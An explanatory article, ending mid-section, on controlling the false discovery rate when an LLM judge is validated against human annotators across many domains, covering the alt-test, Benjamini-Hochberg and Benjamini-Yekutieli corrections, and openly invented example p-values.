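# Controlling the false discovery rate when an LLM judge is validated across many domains and annotators

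## Why validating a judge in many domains produces many p-values

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades, labels or compares items in place of a human annotator. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" usually refers to one model scoring another's output, but *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses it for any labelling that people traditionally did, including sorting climate articles by how they frame the issue and scoring images of skin lesions for signs of melanoma. Judges are faster and much cheaper than people. A careful researcher validates a judge before relying on it. Several people and the judge label the same sample of items, and the researcher tests whether the judge could acceptably replace each person.

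The researcher then has to repeat this in every domain where the judge will be used. A domain is a setting with its own validation, such as a subject area, a language, a dataset, or a single rated aspect of the same items. Each repetition adds tests, and with enough tests a judge will look good on some of them by chance.

### One domain is weak evidence about another

A judge needs to be validated in each domain because one that does well in one domain usually can't be counted on in the next. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. A judge passed if replacing one of three human labels with its own did not lower the panel's agreement by more than a small margin. With the default prompts, 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset passed, and the dataset mattered more than the model. All eleven text judges passed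 on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset called Loneliness. Human annotators agreed very closely on Loneliness (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so a judge can fail even on a task that people find clear.

The differences persist within a single dataset. On the skin-lesion images, Calderon and colleagues found that every judge they tried passed on the colour features, such as a bluish glow, but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. Of the ten aspects rated in a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, all the judges passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. A researcher who had checked only colour or only sensitivity would have overestimated how well the judge performed on the other aspects.

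In a starker example from law, *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used one automated judge to score both answers to law exams and arguments about real Chinese court cases. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.910 on the exams and 0.312 on the cases. Some of that drop may come from the human scores, since the two lawyers who scored the cases agreed with each other only moderately and covered just ten prompts (280 answers). The exams also came with reference answers to check against. Whatever its cause, the drop affects anyone who uses the judge, and they could not have predicted it from the exam result.

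Results also depend on who the annotators are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had separately rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of the three experts and at 0.04 with those of the five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so they were not guessing. The panels worked under different rules, though (the experts saw one another's first-round scores before rating again), so it is unclear why their results differed. Demographic groups can matter too. Omar and colleagues found four judges that passed against the annotators as a whole on a set of conversations rated for safety, but only one of the four passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race.

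As a counterexample, *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) describes judges whose ratings did carry over to a kind of counselling that was new to them. The three rating instruments have a common origin, which probably helped. Even there, someone had to collect expert ratings in the new domain to find out whether the judges' ratings carried over.

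### What a single test can get wrong

A comparison is one test of the judge against one annotator in one domain. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the researcher hopes to reject, is that the judge is worse than the annotator by at least some allowed margin. Calderon and colleagues' alt-test has a null hypothesis of this form.

Each comparison yields one p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's definition: the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the observed one. For a judge, this is roughly how often a sample of items would make it look at least as good as it did here if it were really worse than the annotator by exactly the margin. A p-value below the threshold, usually 0.05, makes the null hypothesis hard to believe, so the researcher rejects it and credits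 the judge with a win. A p-value of 0.03 describes how surprising the data would be if the judge were bad, and does not mean that the judge has a 3% chance of being bad.

A false rejection is the rejection of a null hypothesis that is true, which wrongly credits the judge with a win. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard name for this, a type I error. A threshold of 0.05 limits its probability to 5% in any one test. A test can also fail to reject a null hypothesis that is false, so that a good judge gets no credit. The test's power is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis.

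Power depends heavily on how many items each annotator has labelled, and large validations often have too few labels per annotator. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study in which 288 annotators rated only ten pairs each. One test per annotator would have meant 288 comparisons, nearly all too weak to detect anything, so the researchers reported an average over all annotators instead of counting wins. Spreading a fixed number of labels over more annotators increases the number of tests but reduces the power of each.

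### How the count grows

With one test per annotator in each domain, the number of comparisons is the number of domains times the number of annotators. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has only six comparisons, from two tasks with three annotators each. The judges won against two of the three annotators on one task and all three on the other. Calderon and colleagues give an example with five domains and three annotators each, which makes 15 comparisons. The ten aspects of emotional support, with four expert annotators, require 40 comparisons for a single judge and would require 240 for all six models tried.

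The number of p-values grows faster when a design tests pairs of annotators. For each pair, a researcher might test whether the judge agrees with the two annotators as well as they agree with each other. Six annotators form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so one domain now produces as many p-values as five domains did before. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports agreement for all 36 pairs among nine annotators. Those figures are plain correlations, but testing each one would produce 36 p-values from one domain.

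The danger in this is a matter of simple arithmetic. Take 15 comparisons and suppose the judge is in fact unacceptable in every one, so that all 15 null hypotheses are true, each with a 5% chance of a false rejection. The expected number of false rejections is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54.

A worthless judge would therefore earn at least one win more often than not. For 100 tests, Dror and colleagues calculate five expected false rejections and a 0.994 chance of at least one. The expected number holds whether or not the tests are independent. The 54% figure assumes independence, but comparisons within a domain are not independent because each annotator's score depends on the others' labels. When tests are positively correlated, false rejections tend to cluster, with longer stretches of none in between.

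Omar and colleagues ran their 201 tests at the 0.05 level, so they should expect about ten passes even if no judge deserved one. They found 71, most of which are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) contains 15 tests of a judge against human evaluators, one for each pairing of system and benchmark, and 14 of them gave p-values above 0.05. The null hypothesis there was that the judge and humans do not differ, so a chance rejection counts against the judge. Chance alone would produce about one rejection in 15 tests, so the one observed may be a false positive. The other 14 results don't show that the judge and humans are equivalent, because a test with little power also tends to give large p-values.

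### Error rates for a whole set of tests

To control errors across many tests, a researcher first has to decide which p-values to correct together. Such a set is called a family, and its boundaries are a matter of judgement. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) identified four families in one trial of heart-attack treatments, with 11, 8, 6 and 15 hypotheses.

Within a family, let R be the number of rejections and V the number of those that are false. The researcher sees R but never V. There are two common ways to keep V in check:

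- The familywise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1, in other words that the family contains any false rejection at all.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, the share of rejections that are false. The share counts as zero when nothing is rejected.

If every null hypothesis is true, the two rates are equal, because any rejection is then false and V/R can only be 0 or 1. Both are 54% in the example of the worthless judge. The rates differ if the judge is good enough in some comparisons. Suppose it is good enough in 11 of the 15 and the tests detect all 11, leaving four true null hypotheses. With independent tests at 0.05, the familywise error rate is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, while the FDR is under 2%, because false rejections are infrequent and are counted alongside 11 correct ones. The researcher does not know beforehand which situation applies, so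 needs a procedure that works in either. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) and the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) control the FDR in both, under different assumptions about how the tests depend on one another.

The FDR is the share of wins that are false, averaged over imagined repetitions of the whole study. Even when it is held at 5%, the share in any one table might be zero or well above 5%.

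Some 2026 papers, such as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad), control an FDR among a judge's individual verdicts, which is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. This is a different task from deciding in which domains the judge can replace people.

### Fifteen invented p-values

The following table uses invented numbers to illustrate the disagreements over correction. It covers five domains, A to E, with three annotators in each. The same annotator number may refer to different people in different domains. A domain passes if the researcher rejects at least two of its three null hypotheses.

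| Domain | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Rejections at 0.05 | Passes, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 3 | Yes |
| C | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 3 | Yes |
| D | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.2 | 2 | Yes |
| E | 0.045 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | No |

Without any correction, 12 of the 15 comparisons are wins and the judge passes in four of the five domains. Only 0.75 wins would be expected by chance, so the judge clearly has some merit, but its passes in particular domains are open to doubt. It passes in A on very small p-values, but it would fail in D if 0.035 no longer counted as a rejection.

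The two-out-of-three rule gives some protection against passing a domain by chance. If the judge is unacceptable against all three annotators in a domain and the tests are independent, it passes there less than 1% of the time. The rule protects much less when the judge is good enough for one annotator but not for the other two. Once the test against the first annotator has correctly rejected, the judge needs only one false rejection to pass the domain, and with two chances at 5% each that happens almost 10% of the time. Domain D could be such a case, or the judge could equally be fine there and the third annotator labelled too few items to show it.

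How many of the four passes survive depends on choices that statisticians and practitioners disagree about. One is the level at which to correct. Calderon and colleagues advise correcting all 15 p-values together and then reporting that the judge passes "in X out of 5 domains", but that report counts domains, so there is a case for correcting at the domain level. Another is which guarantee to seek. A researcher might want false wins to be a small share of all wins (the FDR), no false wins at all (the familywise error rate), or only a probable lower bound on the number of domains where the judge truly passes. Dror and colleagues therefore treat "how many?" and "which ones?" as separate questions, and they reject the common habit of answering either by counting the datasets with p below 0.05. A third is whether to correct at all. A clinic that wants a judge only for the colour of skin lesions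 has little reason to care how many other domains were tested.

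## How one comparison between judge and annotator becomes a p-value

The 15 p-values in the table are invented, but the alt-test of Calderon and colleagues produces real ones of the same kind. They designed it for tasks that have no answer key, such as rating how coherent a summary is. Nobody can count a judge's errors without an answer key, so the test measures how well the judge agrees with people. A judge wins against an annotator if it agrees with the other annotators about as well as that annotator does.

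### From labels to a p-value

Suppose three annotators read a news article and answer yes or no when asked if it proposes a solution to a climate problem. The researcher leaves out annotator 1 and uses the other two as the reference. Annotator 1 answered "no", while the other two and the judge answered "yes". For labels like these, the score is accuracy, the share of reference annotators who gave the same label. The judge scores 1 on this article and annotator 1 scores 0. The researcher scores every item this way, then repeats the comparison with annotator 2 left out, and again with annotator 3 left out.

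Numerical ratings need a score that gives credit for near misses, so the alt-test uses the negative root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between a rating and the reference annotators' ratings, with a minus sign so that higher is better. If the reference annotators give a summary 4 and 5, a judge's rating of 4 scores −0.71 and the left-out annotator's rating of 3 scores −1.58.

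For free text, the score is the average similarity to what the reference annotators wrote, and the result can depend on which program the researcher chooses to measure similarity. Calderon and colleagues tried four such programs on KiloGram, a dataset in which crowdworkers describe abstract tangram shapes. Gemini-1.5 Flash passed with two of them and failed with the other two.

The next step turns each pair of scores into two indicators. The judge's indicator is 1 if its score is at least as high as the annotator's, and 0 otherwise. The annotator's indicator is defined the same way with the roles reversed, so both are 1 in a tie. The indicators show who was closer to the reference but not by how much, so a judge that is slightly closer on most items and very wrong on a few will do well.

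Averaging the indicators over all items gives two advantage probabilities. Say there are 100 items, with the annotator closer on 20, the judge closer on 15, and ties on the other 65. The judge's advantage probability over this annotator is

ρ(judge) = (15 + 65) / 100 = 0.80,

and the annotator's over the judge is

ρ(annotator) = (20 + 65) / 100 = 0.85.

They add up to more than 1 because ties count for both sides. Subtracting one from the other cancels the ties and leaves the annotator ahead by 0.05.

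The test then compares this lead with the margin, ε. The null hypothesis is that the true lead is ε or more:

ρ(judge) ≤ ρ(annotator) − ε.

The margin is the annotator's lead over the judge that the researcher is willing to overlook because the judge is faster and cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers, since a judge that replaces an expert saves the most. They also accept any other value the researcher can justify. A margin of 0.2 is generous, since it allows the annotator to be closer to the reference on up to 20 more items in every 100 than the judge is.

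The p-value comes from a one-sided paired t-test. For each item, let d be the annotator's indicator minus the judge's, which is 1 if the annotator was closer, −1 if the judge was, and 0 in a tie. With d̄ for the mean of these differences, s for their standard deviation and n for the number of items,

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n).

In the example d̄ is 0.05 and s is about 0.6. With expert annotators and ε = 0.2,

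t = (0.05 − 0.2) / (0.6 / √100) = −0.15 / 0.06 = −2.5.

If the annotator's true lead were exactly 0.2, about 0.7% of samples would give a t of −2.5 or lower, so p is about 0.007.

The formula needs a reasonable number of items. With fewer than 30, Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that does not assume a normal distribution, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The formula also treats the items as independent, though they may not be. The SummEval dataset they use contains 1,600 summaries, 16 for each of 100 news articles. A judge that misreads one article could misjudge all 16 of its summaries. The 1,600 differences would then carry less information than 1,600 independent ones, and the p-values would be too small.

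### What a rejection establishes

With p at 0.007, the researcher can reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the judge is not worse than this annotator by 0.2 or more. This does not show that the judge is as good as the annotator. The annotator did better in the sample, and the data are consistent with a true lead of up to about 0.15 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Calderon and colleagues describe a rejection as showing that the judge has an advantage "when considering the cost-benefit tradeoff", and the claim of an advantage depends on that qualification. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

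A researcher who wants to show that the judge is better than the annotator should set ε to 0. On the same 100 items, t becomes 0.83 and p rises to about 0.80, so there is no evidence for that claim.

The test also measures how close the judge is to other people, which can differ from how close it is to the truth. A judge that notices something all the annotators missed loses to every one of them on that item. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge always predicts the majority label, or the mean rating when the labels are numbers, and has an advantage probability of 1 over every annotator. With categorical labels, if the left-out annotator chose the majority label, the judge and the annotator tie. If the annotator chose another label, leaving them out removes one supporter from that label and none from the majority label, so the judge is strictly closer to the remaining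 annotators. The alt-test suits researchers who would otherwise have relied on the consensus of a few people, but not those who suspect that the consensus is wrong.

### From wins to a pass

The researcher now has one p-value per annotator and corrects them for multiple testing, for which Calderon and colleagues recommend BY. The winning rate ω is the share of annotators whose null hypotheses the researcher then rejects, and the judge passes if ω is at least one half. That takes two rejections with either three or four annotators, so with four the judge can pass without beating a majority. The one-half threshold is a convention, and Calderon and colleagues suggest a stricter one where mistakes have serious consequences.

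Other researchers have adopted the rule unchanged. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, uses it as the main criterion for its judge, with a margin of 0.15 and a BY correction across the reviewers. The reviewers graded 45 solutions to legal problems using the same rubric, without help from the judge.

Counting wins protects against a misleading average. Calderon and colleagues imagine an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human mean of 60 but outscores only one of the three people, so its winning rate would be a third.

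The test is meant to use at least three annotators, so that leaving one out still leaves a group as the reference. With only two, the reference is a single person, and the test only checks whether the judge agrees with that person about as well as the other annotator does. That person's quirks could then determine the result. A researcher who has one trusted expert and cannot find more can use a variant of the test, which involves recruiting some non-experts and checking whether the judge matches the expert about as well as each non-expert does.

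The winning rate is too coarse for ranking judges. With three annotators it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one. For ranking, Calderon and colleagues average the judge's advantage probabilities over all annotators to get ρ. This average doesn't depend on the margin, and adding items makes it more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. *STATe-of-Thoughts* reported ρ when ten ratings per annotator left the individual tests too weak.

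A judge can have a high ρ and still fail, partly because ρ includes ties. GPT-4o had a ρ of 0.77 on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot conversations, but it beat none of the three experts. GPT-4o-mini had a lower ρ, 0.73, on the skin-lesion images and beat four of the six annotators, even though the margin there was stricter (0.15 instead of 0.2). The number of items probably explains some of the difference, since the lesion annotators had labelled about 500 items each and the MT-Bench experts about 80.

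### What the 2025 experiments found

Calderon and colleagues ran the alt-test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5 Pro and Flash, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v3. All six are old by now, so their pass rates show how that generation of models performed.

With plain instructions and no examples in the prompt, 25 of the 56 pairings of model and dataset passed, and at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. All six models passed at predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, while only Gemini-1.5 Flash passed on KiloGram. When the researchers added four worked examples to the prompt, at least one model also passed on SummEval, bringing the total to nine datasets. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini averaged a winning rate of 0.77 on SummEval over repeated draws of three annotators and 100 items, and Gemini-1.5 Pro averaged 0.59. No model passed on MT-Bench with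 any prompt. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning came closest, with a winning rate of 0.40.

Omar and colleagues reran the alt-test on nine datasets with a mix of 2026 models and small open ones, using a margin of 0.1 and each judge's best prompt. Of 94 pairings, 42 (45%) passed, about the same rate as for the earlier models, although the datasets and margins differed. The result again depended heavily on the dataset. As in the earlier test, every judge passed on CEBaB and none passed on Loneliness. None passed on a collection of texts labelled for irony either.

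### One judge, several aspects

The strongest evidence for testing each domain separately comes from three datasets that Calderon and colleagues split by rated aspect: skin-lesion images (Lesion), machine-written news summaries (SummEval) and replies to queer teenagers (LGBTeen). The table shows how many judges, prompted without examples, passed on each aspect.

| Dataset | Set-up | Judges that passed on each aspect |
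|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 4 judges, 6 annotators, 100 images, ε = 0.15 | Bluish glow 4, number of colours 4, dots and similar structures 2, asymmetry 0, irregular border 0 |
| SummEval | 6 judges, 3 annotators, 1,600 summaries, ε = 0.2 | Coherence 5, relevance 3, consistency 1, fluency 0 |
| LGBTeen | 6 judges, 4 annotators, 88 replies, ε = 0.2 | Sensitivity 5, personal circumstances 2, safety 2, inclusiveness 1, emotional validation 1, support networks 1, mental status 0, resources 0, authenticity 0, completeness 0 |

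These counts come from the detailed results in the appendix, which are slightly less favourable than the paper's main text. For example, the main text reports that all the judges passed on sensitivity, but in the appendix Gemini-1.5 Pro beat only one of the four annotators.

A single test on all aspects together would have hidden both passes and failures on individual aspects. On Lesion as a whole, GPT-4o beat none of the six annotators, yet it passed on both colour features. Gemini-1.5 Pro beat all six on the whole dataset, but only one on asymmetry and none on borders. On LGBTeen, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of the four annotators overall, but passed on only three and two of the ten questions, respectively.

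Some failures on single aspects may reflect a lack of data, because each LGBTeen question had only a tenth of the items. More images would not have prevented others, such as GPT-4o's failure on borders. Its ρ there was 0.21, which means that on average the left-out annotator was strictly closer to the reference on 79% of the images. The annotator's average lead was therefore at least 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58, nearly four times the margin.

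SummEval shows that a pass can mislead too. Only Mistral-v3 passed on consistency. It beat all three experts, although its ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.10. The experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency and Mistral gave a 5 to 97%, so it tied with them most of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always answered 5 would pass. The other models gave more informative ratings but used the scale differently from the experts. GPT-4o-mini gave a 5 to only 31% of the summaries. With four examples in the prompt, that rose to 84%, which probably explains much of the improvement on SummEval. Passing there depended on matching the experts' generosity as well as on telling good summaries from bad.

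To correct for imbalanced labels, Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is, so that a judge can no longer pass by repeating the most common label. By their formula, this weighting would reduce the effective sample size of 100 summaries with SummEval's distribution of consistency scores to about 14.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) has since applied the test one criterion at a time on a much larger scale, covering 103 criteria for grading students' answers in economics and medicine. On 90 of them, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. There were about 56 combinations per criterion, though, and each had its own chance of passing by luck. Across all criteria, 42% of the 5,787 combinations passed, which is a better guide for someone who has to choose a model and prompt before seeing the results.

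### Why p-values within a domain depend on one another

The comparisons in one domain use the same items and the same judge's labels, and they share reference annotators. With three annotators, annotator 3 belongs to the reference both when annotator 1 is left out and when annotator 2 is. Annotator 1, who is compared with the judge in the first comparison, is part of the reference in the second.

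The effect is easiest to see with yes-or-no labels and three annotators who each labelled every item. Each item then falls into one of four cases, if we ignore which annotator dissents and treat swapping "yes" with "no" as the same case.

| Annotators 1, 2, 3 | Judge | Against annotator 1 | Against annotator 2 | Against annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | yes | tie | tie | tie |
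| yes, yes, yes | no | annotator closer | annotator closer | annotator closer |
| no, yes, yes | yes | judge closer | tie | tie |
| no, yes, yes | no | tie | tie | tie |

When the judge contradicts a unanimous panel, it loses to all three annotators at once. It beats an annotator only when it sides with the majority and that annotator dissents.

This makes it possible to work out how strongly the comparisons move together. Let u be the share of items on which the judge contradicts a unanimous panel, and let w be the share on which a given annotator dissents and the judge sides with the other two. That annotator's lead is u − w. If w is the same for all three annotators, the correlation between the item-by-item differences in any two comparisons is

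(u − (u − w)²) / (u + w − (u − w)²).

A judge with u = 0.25 and w = 0.05 trails each annotator by 0.20, so at a margin of 0.2 all three null hypotheses are just barely true. The correlation is 0.81. If the sample happens to contain few of the items that this judge gets wrong, all three p-values will drop together, and the judge may collect three false wins. Section 1 put the chance that such a judge passes a domain at less than 1%, but that assumed independent tests. With a correlation this high, the chance is well above 1%, though it can't exceed 7.5%, because passing takes at least two false wins and the expected number is only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15.

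The correlation is weaker for a better judge, falling to 0.32 when u = 0.05 and w = 0.10. If the judge never contradicts a unanimous panel (u = 0), the correlation becomes slightly negative (−0.11 when w = 0.10). The sign matters for the choice of correction because BH's guarantee covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence, while BY's covers any dependence.

Results from different domains can also be dependent. The same four experts rated the same replies on all ten LGBTeen questions, so a reply that is hard for the judge to rate correctly may lower its score on several questions. Domains with separate items and annotators, such as restaurant reviews and skin lesions, have much less in common.

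## The case for one false discovery rate correction over all comparisons

Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to test a judge in each domain separately but to correct the p-values from all the domains together. The researcher then computes the winning rate ω in each domain from the surviving rejections and reports that the judge passes in X of 5 domains. The advice is a single paragraph in the paper's appendix, which leaves out most of the argument for it.

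The best argument is that X depends on all 15 tests, so a false win in any domain can inflate it. If we correct within each domain, the chance of a false win grows with the number of domains. Suppose the judge is unacceptable against every annotator in all five domains and the tests are independent. Running BH within each domain keeps the chance of a false win at 5% per domain, but the chance of one in at least one domain is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 domains it is 64%. A single BH correction over all the tests keeps it at 5% however many domains there are.

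Controlling the FDR suits a reader who can accept a few false wins among many real ones. A team deciding where to replace annotators is usually in this position. If one win in twenty is false, the judge is somewhat worse than one annotator in one domain, and most of the team's decisions are still sound. Controlling the familywise error rate would guard against even one false win, but it makes real wins harder to detect as the study grows. The Bonferroni correction controls this rate by comparing every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. In the example table that threshold is 0.0033, and the judge passes in A and B. If the researcher adds five more domains that happen to give the same 15 p-values, the threshold falls to 0.0017 and the judge no longer passes in B, although the evidence in B is unchanged. BH gives the same results in the doubled study as in the original because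 it depends on the proportion of small p-values.

A hospital that would be harmed by a single wrong replacement should not use the FDR, because it needs a guarantee about each domain and the FDR is an average over all wins.

### How BH and BY set their thresholds

To apply BH, the researcher chooses a target q, usually 0.05, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, written p(1) to p(m). BH finds the largest i for which

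p(i) ≤ iq/m

and rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. If no i qualifies, it rejects nothing.

BH in effect estimates the share of false wins at each possible cut-off and uses the highest cut-off at which that estimate is no more than q. In the example table, 11 of the 15 p-values are 0.035 or lower. If all 15 null hypotheses were true, we would expect about 15 × 0.035 = 0.525 p-values in that range, so the estimated false share is 0.525/11, or 4.8%. Raising the cut-off to 0.045 would add one more win but raise the estimate to 0.675/12, or 5.6%.

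BH finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then rejects that hypothesis and every hypothesis with a smaller p-value, even those that miss their own thresholds. If a domain's three p-values are all 0.04, BH rejects all three hypotheses because the third p-value is below 3 × 0.05/3 = 0.05, while Bonferroni would reject none because 0.04 is above 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017.

The proof for independent tests is short, and Nguyen and Fithian (2025), in *Controlling the false discovery rate under a non-parametric graphical dependence model*, use a general version of it. Take one true null hypothesis and hold all the other p-values fixed. Let k be the number of rejections BH would make if this hypothesis had a p-value of 0. BH rejects the hypothesis exactly when its real p-value is at most kq/m, and then the total number of rejections is k. The probability of this is at most kq/m, and the false win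 makes up 1/k of all the wins. On average, then, this hypothesis adds at most

(kq/m) × (1/k) = q/m

to the false share. A larger k makes a false win more likely but also makes it a smaller part of the total, and the two effects cancel. If m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, the FDR is at most m₀q/m, which is never more than q. With four true null hypotheses out of 15, it is at most 1.3%.

The cancellation depends on independence. If a true null hypothesis tends to get a small p-value just when there are few other wins, its false win will make up a large part of the total. To bound the damage, divide the range from 0 to q into m slots of width q/m. The p-value of a true null hypothesis lands in any given slot with probability at most q/m (assuming it is uniformly distributed). If it lands in slot k and BH rejects it, there must be at least k rejections, so it makes up at most 1/k of them.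 Adding up the slots gives

(q/m) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m).

BY divides q by the sum in brackets, which restores the guarantee under any dependence at all. It then proceeds exactly like BH.

| Tests | Example with three annotators per domain | BY divides q by | Most lenient BY threshold at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 domain | 1.83 | 0.027 |
| 15 | 5 domains | 3.32 | 0.015 |
| 60 | 20 domains | 4.68 | 0.011 |
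| 300 | 100 domains | 6.28 | 0.008 |

The divisor grows slowly, but it is already large for small studies. BH's most lenient threshold is 0.05 for any number of tests.

### The example table under each correction

With 15 tests and q = 0.05, the BH thresholds rise in steps of 0.0033. The eleventh smallest p-value, 0.035, is below its threshold of 0.0367. The twelfth, 0.045, is above its threshold of 0.04, and the remaining three are far above theirs, so BH rejects eleven hypotheses. The BY thresholds rise in steps of only 0.0010. The sixth smallest p-value, 0.004, is below its threshold of 0.0060, but the seventh, 0.009, is above its threshold of 0.0070, and all later ones also exceed theirs, so BY rejects six.

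| Correction | Wins in A, B, C, D, E | Total wins | Domains passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 12 | A, B, C, D |
| BH on all 15 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 0 | 11 | A, B, C, D |
| BY on all 15 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | A, B |
| BH inside each domain | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 10 | A, B, C |
| BY inside each domain | 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 8 | A, B, C |

The same data therefore support reporting four, three or two of the five domains. Calderon and colleagues recommend BY and don't suggest a different procedure in their advice on several domains, so a researcher who follows their advice exactly would report two.

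That result is hard to defend as a use of the FDR. The Holm procedure, an improved version of Bonferroni, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It rejects the same six hypotheses here. Like BY, Holm is valid under any dependence, but it controls the familywise error rate, which is a stronger guarantee. Researchers choose the FDR to gain power by tolerating a few false wins, and in a study of this size BY can lose all of that gain. The case for one pooled correction is much better if the researcher can justify BH or find something better than BY.

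### How other domains change a verdict

Domain D passes under pooled BH but fails on its own. Its p-values are 0.012, 0.035 and 0.2, so it passes only if 0.035 counts as a win. When D is corrected alone, 0.035 is the second smallest of three p-values and is above its threshold of 0.0333. In the pooled family, the nine wins in A, B and C make it the eleventh smallest of 15, which raises its threshold to 0.0367.

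Whether D passes therefore depends on results from other domains. Suppose the p-value for annotator 3 in domain B had been 0.2 instead of 0.02. B would still pass with two wins, but 0.035 would now be the tenth smallest p-value, with a threshold of 0.0333, and D would fail. D would pass if the researcher had studied only A and D, but with only D and E, BH would reject nothing and D would lose even its win at 0.012.

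A reasonable defence of this is that a borderline result is more likely to be real if the judge has done well in nearly all the other comparisons than if it has failed in nearly all of them. This defence is weaker when the domains are less similar, and judges often do well in one domain and badly in another.

Correcting over all comparisons at once also lets a researcher weaken the correction for a hard domain by adding easy ones. Suppose the judge is unacceptable against all three annotators in one hard domain, and the researcher adds 19 easy domains in which it beats every annotator by a wide margin. Only three of the 60 null hypotheses are true, so the FDR under BH is at most 3 × 0.05/60, or 0.25%. The easy wins keep this overall rate low by diluting the false ones, but they also raise the thresholds for the hard domain to almost 0.05, which leaves it with almost no correction. If the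 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win there is about 14%, compared with 5% when BH covers that domain alone.

Padding the family with easy domains can't make 0.035 count under BY, because BY's most lenient threshold is 0.027 for three tests and falls as tests are added. But the researcher can still improve the result by dropping E, where the judge clearly fails. The family then shrinks to 12 tests, and the seventh threshold rises from 0.0070 to 0.0094. C's second p-value, 0.009, now counts as a win, and "2 of 5" becomes "3 of 4". Either way, the researcher has to fix the list of domains before seeing any results, and the list should contain the domains where someone plans to use the judge.

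### Efron's argument about combining tests

In *Simultaneous inference*, Efron (2008) objected to pooling as the default. He compared brain scans of six dyslexic children and six other children at 15,443 locations. BH at q = 0.1 found 198 significant locations, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron ran BH on each half separately, he found 281 in the front and none in the back. Pooling had missed real candidates in the front half and produced doubtful ones in the back.

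He also derived a formula for how far a group's own false discovery rate can be from the pooled one. Translated into judges and domains, it is roughly

rate in the domain = pooled rate × (domain's share of all false wins) / (domain's share of all wins).

If the pooled rate is 5%, a domain with half of the false wins but only a tenth of all wins has a rate of 25%. The padded family above is an extreme case of this.

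Separate corrections would avoid this, and Efron argues that they usually do little harm to the error rate for the whole study. Splitting a Bonferroni family in half doubles the familywise error rate unless the researcher adjusts the level, but if the false discovery rate is 5% in each part, it should also be about 5% when the parts are combined. Efron warns that this can fail when the expected number of rejections is very small, and the 23% for the worthless judge is an example. Each domain usually has no wins, but when any domain does have one, every win in the study is false.

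Efron's objection to pooling is strongest for large groups. The two halves of the brain in his example each contained thousands of tests, enough to estimate a separate false discovery rate. By his calculation, a reasonably accurate estimate takes about ten expected rejections, and a domain with three annotators can have at most three. A researcher with three annotators per domain therefore has a stronger reason to pool than the neuroscientists had, but can't tell from three p-values whether a domain's false discovery rate is far from the pooled one.

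Separate correction makes more sense when different people will act on different domains. A dermatologist and someone running a restaurant website make unrelated decisions, and neither benefits from a low average false discovery rate over both domains. If a study's main result is the number of domains in which the judge passed, its author is making a claim about all the domains and should correct over them together.

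### Do the judge's comparisons meet BH's condition?

BH's guarantee extends beyond independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the bound m₀q/m also holds under "positive regression dependence" on the true null hypotheses, as Lyu and Wang (2026) recount in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*. Under this condition, a higher p-value for a true null hypothesis must not make the other p-values more likely to be low. More exactly, take any event that still holds when p-values rise, such as "at least ten of the 15 are above 0.05". Its probability given the p-value of a true null hypothesis must never fall as that p-value rises.

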